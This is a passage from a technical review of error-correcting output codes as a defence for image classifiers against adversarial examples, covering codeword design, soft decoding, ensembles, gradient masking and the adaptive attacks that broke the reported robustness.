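Very large text collections gave similar results. On one with 12,294 categories, a 56-bit code classified 10.2% of documents correctly when codewords were assigned to categories at random, and 13.2% when similar categories had similar codewords. With 879 bits, the figures were 22.0% and 23.8%, the second slightly above the 23.3% for a scheme with one member per category. On an image collection with 1,000 classes, the gain was very small for the longest code (94.9% against 95.3%), probably because its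 codewords were almost equally far apart.

All these members were simple classifiers, for which an awkward grouping is a serious obstacle. Evron and colleagues expect deep networks to benefit too, because an easier task can still lower the training loss once the network makes no training errors. Kujawa, Booth and Vercauteren (2025) found only a small effect in *Beyond one-hot encoding?*, where they trained a deep network to label 108 structures in brain scans with a 14-bit code. They treated two structures as similar if they touched in the training scans, and assigned codewords on that basis. The overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 72.4 with the matched codewords and 71.9 with a random assignment, and the difference was not significant. The one-hot code scored 82.4.

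### Similar classes under attack

One objection to giving similar classes similar codewords in a defence is that an attacker who will accept any wrong answer tends to choose a class that resembles the true one. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with twenty steps of PGD and found that its errors clustered among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog. Robust accuracy was 71.9% for ships but only 21.2% for cats.

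The dense code that Gupta and Amin attacked has codewords between 8 and 14 bits apart. If the codewords for cat and dog are 8 bits apart, four wrong bits are enough for a tie, whereas codewords 14 bits apart would require seven. Gupta and Amin therefore advise giving hard-to-separate classes codewords that are further apart, though they warn that computing class similarity efficiently for large image datasets is itself a research problem. According to Evron and colleagues, Wan and colleagues altered a Hadamard code so that its distances were no longer equal, then gave the most easily confused classes distant codewords.

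The bound in Derivation 2, by contrast, favours giving similar classes similar codewords, provided that the easier tasks this creates make the members more robust. Reordering the rows leaves the bound's factor of 2*N*/*d* unchanged, so any gain in the members' robustness would improve the guarantee. Evron and colleagues did not test whether easier tasks bring that gain, because they measured only clean accuracy, and a task that is easy on ordinary images can still be easy to attack.

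The bound also treats every pair of classes as if it were the closest, so it says nothing about what extra distance between cat and dog would add. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat, and each member that separates cat from dog then errs independently with the same probability. Counting a tie as a success, the attacker reaches dog with these probabilities:

| Chance that each member errs | Codewords 8 apart | Codewords 14 apart |
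|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 9% |
| 50% | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 94% | 97% |

The extra distance helps considerably when most members resist the attack and hurts slightly when most of them fail. It also requires more members to distinguish cat from dog, which may be the task they are worst at. If the members fail together, as in the model behind Derivation 4, the extra distance makes no difference, because one change flips every member that separates cat from dog, whether there are 8 or 14.

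Another way to use class similarity is to group similar labels and construct a code from the groups. Youn, Kwon and colleagues (2022) do this in *Construction of Error Correcting Output Codes for Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They measure similarity with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions in which the classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. Evron and colleagues count this method among those that give similar classes distant codewords. Youn and colleagues report higher clean accuracy and better adversarial robustness than earlier deep classifiers with output codes. Such a comparison tests the grouping and the new construction together, so it doesn't show how much the grouping contributed.

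Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the question. It would attack the same code, with the same kind of members, once with similar codewords assigned to similar classes and once with dissimilar ones. Evron and colleagues called for this experiment in 2023 and suggested that similar codewords might be better for ordinary accuracy and dissimilar ones for robustness. The closest evidence is the dense code's advantage over the optimised one on MNIST, which Gupta and Amin attribute to the unequal distances between its codewords. But the two codes also have different columns, and nobody had matched the dense code's larger distances to the digits that are hardest to tell apart.

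### Learning the code during training

The codewords can also be learned during training. They are then usually real-valued rather than binary, and decoding picks the class whose codeword is closest in direction to the network's output.

Shaikh (2021), in *The Effect of Error Correcting Output Codes and Learnable Output Codes*, compared learned and fixed codes. To learn the codes, one network turns the image into a string of 16 numbers, and a second turns each class label into another such string. Training alternates between the two networks so that the strings for an image and its correct class come to match. Shaikh expected the codes for automobile and truck to end up closer than those for automobile and horse. Evron and colleagues later found that giving similar classes similar codes was best for clean accuracy.

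A further version added a penalty on the distance between each learned codeword and the corresponding row of a Hadamard matrix. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a single network producing all the outputs in every case:

| Output code | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 86.6 | 8 | 11 |
| Fixed Hadamard, 16 bits | 86.2 | 34 | 16 |
| Learned | 87.1 | 13 | 17 |
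| Learned, with Hadamard penalty | 87.7 | 10 | 16 |

The learned codes were slightly better than the fixed code on clean images and much worse under PGD, but the difference disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The PGD result fits the idea that similar codewords help accuracy and harm robustness, while the Carlini–Wagner result does not, so the fixed code's 34% may partly reflect a weak PGD attack. Shaikh also trained the fixed and learned codes with different loss functions, and doesn't report the distances between learned codewords, which would show whether similar classes ended up close. The only PGD budget Shaikh states is 0.3, which is common on MNIST but nearly ten times the usual one on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear what budget produced these figures. Dividing the Hadamard code among several networks mattered far more than whether the code was fixed or learned, raising accuracy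 to 55% under PGD and 75% under Carlini–Wagner.

### Contrastive codes

In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen learn the code by contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. It needs no class labels. Their starting point is SimCLR, an existing method of this kind. If *z_i* and *z_j* are the network's final outputs for two copies of one image, the contrastive loss is

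$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss falls as the two copies move together and other images move away.

Chou and Chen insert one extra layer before the final outputs, and its values serve as the code. During pretraining they add a column separation loss, the sum of the cosines between every two of these values as they vary over a batch of images. Its purpose is to stop different columns from carrying the same information, but its formula doesn't achieve this. **Derivation 7:** if *u_j* is the list of values in column *j* over the batch, scaled to length 1, then for *n* columns

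$$\sum_{j<k} u_j\cdot u_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Big\lVert\sum_j u_j\Big\rVert^2 - n\right) \ge -\frac{n}{2}.$$

The formula reaches its minimum of −*n*/2 whenever the columns add up to zero, as they do if half of them repeat a single task and the other half are its complement. Unrelated columns have a higher loss, 0. The formula thus favours complements, although a column and its complement define the same task. Squaring each cosine would correct this. In practice the contrastive loss should prevent this extreme case, because a single repeated task can't tell many images apart.

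Class labels are used only after pretraining. Each class's codeword is the average of the code layer's values over a set of labelled images from that class. Fine-tuning then combines several losses. One is the usual classification loss, and another is zero once the cosine between an image's output and its own class's codeword reaches 0.5. The row separation loss has the same form as the contrastive loss and pulls an image's output towards others of its class and away from the codewords of other classes. Fine-tuning does not use the column separation loss.

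The three variants differ in when the codewords stop changing. ACL-PF computes them once, after pretraining, and then fine-tunes the network. ACL-CFPC recomputes them for every batch and adds a penalty on the largest cosine between any two codewords. Lowering this cosine is the real-valued counterpart of raising the minimum distance. ACL-TFC trains a network from scratch to match the final codewords from ACL-CFPC, which stay fixed.

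Chou and Chen compared these with an ordinary network and with SimCLR followed by ordinary fine-tuning. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary | SimCLR | ACL-PF | ACL-CFPC | ACL-TFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 86.3 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 4.6 | 20.0 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
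| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 29.2 | 39.5 | 46.8 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 7.8 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 35.1 |
| GTSRB, none | 92.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 57.9 |
| GTSRB, FGSM | 36.8 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 33.3 |
| GTSRB, PGD | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 13.0 |

ACL-TFC has the highest accuracy under PGD on all three datasets, but on road signs it loses a third of its clean accuracy and does worse than the ordinary network under FGSM. The other two variants keep their clean accuracy but offer almost no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10. On road signs, SimCLR without any output code does better than both under PGD.

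These results provide little evidence on whether learning a code makes a better defence than choosing one. Chou and Chen state that their models outperform hand-designed and random codes, but their experiments include neither. They also did not test adversarial training, which they suggest combining with their method in future work. They ran only FGSM and PGD, and do not report the budget or the number of steps. Even 14.5% is well below the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, though the comparison is loose because the budget is missing.

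### When one network produces the whole code

All the outputs in Chou and Chen's models come from one layer of one network, so a change to the image that disturbs the network's features can disturb the whole code. A proof in *HiER-BLS* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows how little a code may add in such a design. The paper's method also fits the code to the data, by starting with a pool of columns and removing those whose absence improves accuracy on held-out examples. The paper studies errors in the network's weights, not altered inputs, but part of its analysis applies to both.

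When a network's features are fixed and its output weights minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, training it to predict codewords gives exactly the same outputs as training it to predict one-hot labels and multiplying the resulting class scores by the code matrix. The rows of a 16-bit Hadamard code are at right angles when written as +1s and −1s, so with soft decoding the coded network makes the same decision as the one-hot network on every input, and the two networks have the same adversarial examples.

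Fitting the distances to the classes doesn't help much here either. **Derivation 8:** if *f_a* is the one-hot score of class *a* and *d_ab* the distance between the codewords of *a* and *b*, the decoder's score for *a* exceeds its score for *b* by

$$2\,d_{ab}\,(f_a-f_b) + 2\sum_{j\ne a,b} f_j\,(d_{jb}-d_{ja}).$$

This follows from Zhang, Chen and Liu's formula for the decoded scores, because the dot product of two codewords of +1s and −1s is the code length minus twice their distance. Moving the codewords for cat and dog further apart multiplies the gap between their one-hot scores but can't reverse its sign. If an attack on a picture of a cat has raised the dog's one-hot score above the cat's, the decoder can get the right answer only if the scores of the other eight classes offset that gap.

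Chou and Chen train the features along with the outputs, so the proof doesn't cover their networks. A code can still make these networks more robust by changing which features they learn.

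## How are the members trained and their outputs combined?

In the ensembles that Verma and Swami built in 2019, a few networks each produce part of the code, and the decoder uses their unrounded outputs. On CIFAR-10, under PGD at a budget of 0.031, they reported a robust accuracy of 7.0% for an ordinary network, 9.9% for a single network with a 16-bit code, and 51.5%, 57.4% and 60.1% for ensembles with 16, 32 and 64 bits. Philippon and Gagné report that attacks designed for the defence reduced the 32-bit ensemble's accuracy from 57.4% to below 5% at the same budget. Later researchers still kept much of the design, including its decoder.

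### The soft decoder

A network's last layer produces one real number for each output, known as a logit. Let **z** be the list of *N* logits from all the networks, and write the codeword **C**_k of class *k* with +1s and −1s. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1, and the decoder then computes

$$p(k) = \frac{\max(\tanh(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{C}_k,\,0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\tanh(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{C}_i,\,0)}.$$

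The dot product measures how well the outputs agree with a codeword. Taking the larger of this value and 0 avoids negative probabilities.

In the seven-bit code for airplane, ship, frog and horse, the frog's codeword is 0011001. Suppose a photograph of a frog produces the outputs −0.9, −0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, −0.9 and 0.8, so that only the fifth bit is wrong. The dot products are 4.4 for frog, 0.6 for ship, 0.4 for airplane and −2.4 for horse. The decoder gives frog a probability of 81%, ship 11%, airplane 7% and horse 0%.

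A class should get a probability of 1 when the ensemble outputs its codeword exactly. Verma and Swami concluded that the rows of the code matrix must therefore be orthogonal, as they are in a Hadamard code. But the formula only requires the dot products between different rows to be zero or negative, which is true of any code whose minimum distance is at least half its length.

One wrong bit substantially lowers the true class's probability. With a 16-bit Hadamard code, perfect outputs give the true class a dot product of 16 and every other class 0. If one bit flips completely, the true class drops to 14, and each class whose codeword has the opposite value in that position rises to 2. With five such classes, the true class's probability is 14/24, or 58%, even though no other class scores above 2.

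### When one bit outvotes the rest

Hard decoding gives every wrong bit the same weight, but soft decoding does not. **Derivation 9:** let *m_j* be the output for bit *j* multiplied by its correct value, so that it is positive for a right bit and negative for a wrong one. A target class overtakes the true class exactly when

$$\sum_{j \in D} m_j < 0,$$

where *D* is the set of positions in which their codewords differ. A position where the two codewords agree adds the same amount to both dot products. A position where they differ adds *m_j* to the true class and subtracts it from the target.

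Suppose the frog photograph now produces −0.9, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.9. The fifth bit is still the only wrong one, so hard decoding would output frog. But the four bits that separate frog from ship contribute 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 and 0.1, which sum to −0.6, so the soft decoder outputs ship with a probability of 60%. When two codewords are 8 bits apart, one confidently wrong bit is enough to reverse the soft decoder's choice between them if the other seven average less than about 0.14 in the right direction.

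The effect can also help the defender. If five of eight bits are wrong at −0.1 and three are right at 0.9, the sum is 2.2 and the true class wins, whereas hard decoding would choose the target. But the guarantee that a code with *d* = 8 corrects any three wrong bits no longer applies, and neither does Derivation 1, which relies on that guarantee.

A replacement guarantee needs the size of each logit as well as its sign. Suppose no logit changes by more than *L* times the change in the image, and let *y_j* be the logit for bit *j* on the original image, counted as positive if the bit is right. A change of size δ then cannot put another class ahead if, for every such class,

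$$\sum_{j \in D} \tanh(y_j - L\delta) > 0.$$

If *L* = 1 and two codewords differ in eight bits, seven with *y* = 2 and one with *y* = 0.5, hard decoding is safe against changes smaller than 2, and soft decoding against changes smaller than about 1.87. If three of the eight bits have *y* = 0.5, hard decoding is still safe up to 2, but soft decoding only up to about 1.5. The loss is moderate because pushing a logit close to zero takes almost as large a change as flipping its sign.

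### The case against softmax

Verma and Swami adopted this decoder because they distrusted softmax, the usual way of turning logits into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{z_i}}.$$

With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. It gives both classes a probability of at least 10% only if the logits are within 2.2 of each other, which is a narrow diagonal strip in a plot of one logit against the other. With more classes, the region where two of them are about equally likely is close to a hyperplane, which has almost no volume. Verma and Swami concluded that softmax gives confident predictions almost everywhere, so an attacker who pushes the logits across the strip gets a confident wrong answer.

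For a one-hot code, their alternative applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), to each logit separately and then divides each result by the total. If both logits are large, both classes get a probability of about 50%. Their plot covers logits from −10 to 10 on each axis. By calculation, both classes get at least 10% in 46% of that square with the logistic decoder, compared with 21% with softmax.

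They inferred that an attacker now has to lower the right logit and raise the wrong one at the same time, but lowering the right one can be enough. If the right logit starts at 6 and the wrong one at −6, raising the wrong logit to 10 gives the wrong class 98% under softmax but only 50% under the logistic decoder. Lowering the right logit to −10 instead gives the wrong class 98% under both, because the logistic function is almost the same as the exponential for very negative logits.

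A NeurIPS reviewer of Verma and Swami's paper objected to using volume at all, because what matters is where a network's logits tend to fall, and they need not fall evenly over the plot. Doubling the plotted range would cut softmax's uncertain share from 21% to 11% without changing the network.

Some of Verma and Swami's own measurements support the reviewer. They gave their CIFAR-10 models images of random noise and counted how often the highest class probability was below 0.9. The share was 40% for the ordinary softmax network, 49% for the logistic one and 99.9% for the 16-bit ensemble. It was also 98% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which uses softmax. On MNIST, however, the adversarially trained network was below 0.9 on only 35% of noise images, and the logistic decoder raised the share from 27% to 68%. Both the decoder and the training therefore affect confidence.

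The argument for distant codewords had a similar gap. If *J* is the matrix of gradients of the logits with respect to the image, a small change δ*x* in the image moves the logits by at most ‖*J*‖‖δ*x*‖. Verma and Swami argued that an attacker must therefore change the image more when codewords are further apart. This assumes that ‖*J*‖ does not grow along with the distance between codewords. The reviewer pointed out that a repetition code also increases this distance, and doubted that it could offer any benefit. Repeating every output four times doubles both the distance between logits and ‖*J*‖, so the required image change stays the same. Verma and Swami replied in the published paper that they had found ‖*J*‖ comparable across decoders and codes on several datasets.

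### Several bits per network

A longer code helps little if one network computes all of it. Verma and Swami's single network with a 16-bit code has 390 more parameters than their softmax network, which is exactly the number that six more outputs would add if each is a weighted sum of the same 64 features plus a constant.

They trained four networks that shared no parameters, each predicting a quarter of the bits, so that the bits would not all depend on the same features. For one-hot codes with ten outputs, they used two networks with five bits each. They expected the errors to be less correlated than in an ordinary ensemble because each network learns different columns. For further gains, they suggested varying the architectures or rotating the training images.

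The reported totals for all four CIFAR-10 ensembles fit a design in which each network has a body of 500,864 parameters that its bits share, plus 19,625 parameters for each bit. The number of networks stays at four as the code grows from 16 to 64 bits, so the number of bits per network grows from 4 to 16.

Bits that share a network body can fail together, so protection depends partly on how many networks an attacker has to fool. **Derivation 10:** if the bits that separate two classes are spread evenly over *K* networks, and a fooled network outputs all the bits of the target class, then fooling *K*/2 networks forces a tie. With four networks this takes two, whether the code has 16 bits or 64, so lengthening the code without adding networks gives no extra protection of this kind.

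An uneven spread is worse, and a Sylvester matrix can easily produce one. If its rows and columns are numbered from 0 and the four networks are given columns 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, then classes 0 and 4 (airplane and deer on CIFAR-10) have the same bits in columns 0–3 and 8–11. Only two of the networks distinguish them, with four bits each. Completely fooling one of those two produces a tie, and under soft decoding the slightest weakening of the other then makes the target class win.

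The same problem affects 8 of the 45 pairs of classes, including two pairs that look alike, airplane and ship, and automobile and truck. For the other 37 pairs, each of the four networks has two separating bits. The first network's task shows where the trouble comes from. It has to sort the ten classes into only four groups:

- airplane, deer and ship
- automobile, dog and truck
- bird and frog
- cat and horse

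Whether Verma and Swami's ensembles had this weakness depends on the order of their bits. They report taking the first ten rows of the Hadamard matrix, but the main text of their paper does not give the column order. In the post *Error Correcting Output codes*, Nair (2023) printed a 16-bit matrix and the short program that generates it. Nair links to Verma and Swami's code repository but does not state that the program comes from there. The program replaces half of the top ten entries in the constant first column, shuffles the rows and the columns, and keeps ten rows.

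This order is much better because, when four networks take the columns of Nair's matrix four at a time, at least three networks distinguish each pair of classes, and all four distinguish 37 pairs. Replacing the constant column also puts 24 pairs 9 bits apart instead of 8. The one remaining weak pair is classes 4 and 8, which differ in eight bits. One network outputs four of those bits, so fooling it alone still forces a tie. It is unconfirmed whether the original experiments used this order.

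The choice of rows matters even more for the longer codes. **Derivation 11:** the first ten rows of the 32-bit Sylvester matrix are the 16-bit code written twice, and those of the 64-bit matrix are the same code written four times. This is because each doubling puts a copy of the matrix to the right of the original, and the first ten rows all lie in the top half of the result. If "the first ten rows" is meant literally, the 64-bit ensemble would therefore have no task that the 16-bit ensemble lacks. With the columns in order, its four networks would all learn the same 16-bit code, making it an ordinary ensemble with an unusual output format. The reviewer had doubts about this repetition code. Shuffling the rows before choosing ten, as Nair's program does, would usually avoid exact repeats.

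### What each change appeared to add

Verma and Swami compared models that introduce the decoder, the code and the separate networks step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

| Decoder and code | Networks | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one-hot | 1 | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8 | 8.2 |
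| Logistic, one-hot | 1 | 86.5 | 6.0 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Tanh, 16 bits | 1 | 86.6 | 9.9 | 8 | 42.1 |
| Logistic, one-hot | 2 | 87.7 | 10.0 | 24 | 38.2 |
| Tanh, 16 bits | 4 | 88.8 | 51.5 | 76 | 92.9 |
| Tanh, 32 bits | 4 | 89.1 | 57.4 | 78 | 89.8 |
| Tanh, 64 bits | 4 | 89.6 | 60.1 | 76 | not tested |
| Adversarially trained softmax | 1 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 8 | 92.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the new decoder did not help against PGD. Increasing the distance between codewords added about four points on its own, as did dividing a one-hot code between two networks. Only the combination produced a large gain. On MNIST, greater distance and separate networks each added about 30 points alone.

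The combination also raised the number of networks from two to four, so it was not a clean test. The loss function may have changed as well. Shaikh, who re-implemented the models in 2021, trained the logistic ones with cross-entropy on each output and the tanh ones with a hinge loss, which is zero for any bit that is correct by a set margin. A fairer comparison would have included four networks that each used the same 16-bit code, or four that used one-hot codes.

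Under similar attacks, Shaikh measured ensemble accuracy of 55% with 16 bits and 59% with 32, close to the original results. For the single network with a 16-bit code, Shaikh measured 34% under PGD, while Verma and Swami reported 9.9%. Using separate networks therefore added 21 points in Shaikh's tests and 42 in Verma and Swami's. The agreement on the ensembles shows that the reported accuracy was reproducible with standard attacks, but not that the ensembles were robust.

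Verma and Swami's ensembles also beat the adversarially trained network at budgets above 0.031, although they were trained without adversarial examples and had at most about a fifteenth of its parameters. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the budget grew, which Verma and Swami considered crucial evidence against gradient masking. This check doesn't rule out masking, because an attack with poor gradients can succeed when it is allowed very large changes to the image, yet miss much smaller changes that would also have worked.

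### Training the members together

In Shaikh's version of the tanh ensembles, each output has its own hinge loss, so nothing in training encourages the networks to differ beyond the different bits they predict. Song and colleagues instead train all the members together with a single loss, which measures how well the members predict their bits and includes an entropy term that rewards diversity among them. The members also pass their features through one shared final layer. A tanh decoder compares the outputs with the codewords, as in Verma and Swami's design.

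Because the members share a final layer, two members that must output different bits for the same image need different features for it, since identical features would produce identical outputs. **Derivation 12:** if the shared layer computes *w* · *g* + *b* from a member's features *g*, and two members output opposite bits with logits of magnitude at least 1, their features for that image are at least 2/‖*w*‖ apart. The two logits differ by *w* · (*g*₁ − *g*₂), which must have magnitude at least 2 because the logits have opposite signs.

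Two members can have different features and still share a weakness. For example, suppose *b* = 0 and the second member's features are the first's with every sign reversed. Their features are far apart, but their bits are always opposite, so any change to the image that flips one bit also flips the other. Column separation has to rule out this case, since the two members have complementary tasks. Members with merely similar tasks could still come close to it by detecting the same patterns and giving them opposite signs. A term that rewards diverse outputs on training images does not guarantee different weaknesses either, because it does not directly control how the outputs respond to an attack.

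Song and colleagues tested their ensembles with white-box attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and with black-box attacks. The 30-bit ensemble's 71.6% accuracy under PGD looks implausibly high for a model not trained on adversarial examples, because it comes close to the RobustBench record at a larger budget.

They present joint training as a complement to adversarial training and combine the two. The combination is easier to interpret because adversarial training can make each member harder to fool, while diversity only makes it harder to fool several members with the same change.

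Joint training requires holding all the members in memory together, and adding a column later means retraining the ensemble or giving up the joint loss. Members with separate losses can be trained one after another, as in Gupta and Amin's greedy method.

### The cost of separate features

Sharing a final layer saves almost nothing, because the layer is tiny. With 64 features it has 65 parameters, so sixteen separate copies would need only 975 more. The expensive part is the body that computes the features. The parameter counts of Verma and Swami's CIFAR-10 ensembles make it possible to estimate the cost of other arrangements, in millions of parameters:

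| Arrangement | 16 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One body for all bits | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Four bodies (Verma and Swami) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| One body per bit | 8.3 | 33.3 |

Giving each bit its own body makes the 16-bit ensemble 3.6 times as large and the 64-bit ensemble ten times as large. Even the 64-bit version would be smaller than the adversarially trained network in the comparison, which has 45.9 million parameters.

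A compromise is to share only the early layers. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, did this with VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network. They trained it as an ordinary classifier, then shared its first six layers across all bits and gave each bit its own copy of the other ten, which they trained further. The resulting ensembles misclassified 13.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 2.1% of MNIST digits and 1.3% of traffic signs. The traffic-sign ensemble used a 32-bit code for 32 classes.

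Sharing the early layers helps more when computation is scarce than when memory is. In a standard VGG-16, the first six layers hold only about 8% of the convolutional weights, so sharing them barely reduces the size of the ensemble. But on images of 32 by 32 pixels, they account for about half of the convolutional multiplications, because early layers work at the highest resolution. Sharing them across sixteen branches cuts the computation for each image by nearly half.

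The branches were quite independent. While attacking the ensemble, Zhang and colleagues found that they could change one output bit and leave the others almost unchanged. Codes need this independence when errors are accidental, but it also lets an attacker work on the bits one at a time.

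## Did the reported robustness survive attacks designed for it?

It did not. Verma and Swami had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced this to under 5% at the same budget with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The original attack had missed most of the adversarial examples because it followed a misleading gradient.

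### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist within the budget but PGD does not find them by following the gradient. A tester who relies on PGD then counts the image as robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Some designs had a step with no usable gradient. Others transformed the image at random, so the gradient changed between runs. Others used such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. A designer can also mask gradients by accident, when rounding errors corrupt them.

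Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, each of them a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than a many-step attack such as PGD.
- An attacker without the network's weights succeeds more often than one who has them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes within the budget fool the classifier on images where the gradient-based attack failed.
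- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They acknowledge that these signs may not reveal every case.

### The argument over one graph

Verma and Swami checked for gradient masking by attacking 200 test images at a range of budgets and plotting the accuracy. On MNIST, their ensembles' accuracy fell sharply around a budget of 0.5 and approached zero at larger budgets, which they took as evidence of genuine robustness. Tramèr and colleagues noted that accuracy on the same graph was still nearly 40% at 0.5 and concluded that the defence was masking its gradients.

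At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the share of images in the most common class (Derivation 13).

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for images from only one class.

The most common digit in the MNIST test set accounts for about 11% of images. If the attack left 40% accuracy, it missed adversarial examples on at least 29% of all images, or nearly three-quarters of those counted as robust. The standard error for a sample of 200 images is about 3.5 points, too small to explain the gap.

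Verma and Swami themselves used the grey image to explain why accuracy drops around a perturbation size of 0.5. But true accuracy must already have collapsed by that point, while their measured accuracy was still falling. Their CIFAR-10 graph stops at 0.3, so it can't be checked in the same way.

Another reason to doubt the reported robustness is that Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble kept 100% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini–Wagner attack. In its basic form, that attack doesn't limit how much it changes an image, so it should have succeeded on every image unless they imposed a limit.

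### Why the decoder misled the attack

The problem was how the program calculated the ensemble's output. It passed each logit through a sigmoid (an S-shaped function such as tanh), took a logarithm, and applied softmax. The attack's loss then required another logarithm.

On paper, the first logarithm and the softmax cancel. If *v_k* is the decoder's score for class *k*, then

$$\frac{e^{\ln v_k}}{\sum_i e^{\ln v_i}} = \frac{v_k}{\sum_i v_i},$$

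which is the decoder's original formula. The extra steps therefore don't change the ensemble's predictions. They can still ruin the gradient, because a computer calculates it one step at a time with rounded numbers. Tramèr and colleagues considered the chain extremely unstable and suspected that it had caused the masking.

The formulas show several ways this could happen. The slope of tanh is 1 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.01 at a logit of 3. Above a logit of about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. Bits predicted with high confidence therefore have almost no influence on the direction in which PGD moves, so the attack works mainly on uncertain bits, although it may need to flip some of the others.

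The decoder also replaces negative scores with 0. In the earlier example of a frog photograph, the horse's codeword scored −2.4, which the decoder treats as 0. A slightly different output would still give 0, so the gradient contains no information about how to make the ensemble answer "horse".

The logarithm creates the opposite problem. Its slope is 1/*v*, which is very large when a class's score is close to zero. The computer must multiply that slope by a tiny probability, and at exactly zero it may have to multiply infinity by zero, which is undefined.

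### The repaired attack

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm from the attack's calculation. They also replaced the usual loss with a hinge loss, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score of any other class. The slope of the hinge loss does not shrink as the ensemble becomes more confident. These changes alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20%.

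They then made the search more thorough by targeting each of the nine wrong classes separately, from five random starting points each. They also counted a success at any of PGD's 100 steps, even if a later step undid it. This search takes up to 4,500 steps per image and brought accuracy below 5%. Repairing the loss had already caused most of the fall from 57%.

Adversarial training held up much better under similar scrutiny. Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at the same budget and found no sign of masked gradients. The network kept 47% accuracy, the same as in the original comparison. The coded ensembles had seemed to beat this network, and the conference's meta-review of Verma and Swami's paper had called the results "very promising", especially those for CIFAR-10.

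Tramèr and colleagues at least partly broke thirteen defences, including output codes and two other ensembles. One of these two used a training penalty to make its members' predictions more diverse. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Here the gradients were sound, but the designers had run PGD for only ten steps. A larger step size and 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs combined with a different type of attack reduced it to 0%. The other ensemble mixed networks of different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

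None of the attacks required a new technique. Nearly all the teams that designed the defences had already tried some adaptive attack, often one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to every team before publication. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

### Aiming at a chosen class

Making a classifier give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give just any wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues tested output codes with targeted attacks, choosing a wrong class at random for each image. Their ensembles had one branch per bit, which kept the bits more separate than Verma and Swami's four networks did.

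Their attack ignores the decoder and works directly on the logits. Let *t_i* be bit *i* of the target class's codeword, written as +1 or −1, and *z_i* the logit for that bit. The attack looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\min\Big(\min_i 2t_i z_i(x+\delta),\; c\Big).$$

The product *t_i z_i* is positive when bit *i* matches the target codeword. The attack increases the smallest of these products, so each step works on the bit furthest from matching until a different bit is furthest. The margin *c* sets how large the smallest product must be before the attack stops increasing it. The weight λ balances success against the size of the change to the input, and the attack searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful change.

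Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 images from each dataset. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for comparison, in a version adapted to the decoder's class scores, and also used its standard form on an ordinary one-hot network. The table gives success rates for the longest searches. The numbers in brackets are typical changes per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios they report:

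| Images | Code, new attack | Code, Carlini–Wagner | One-hot, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% (3.1) | 92.6% (3.6) | 100% (2.6) |
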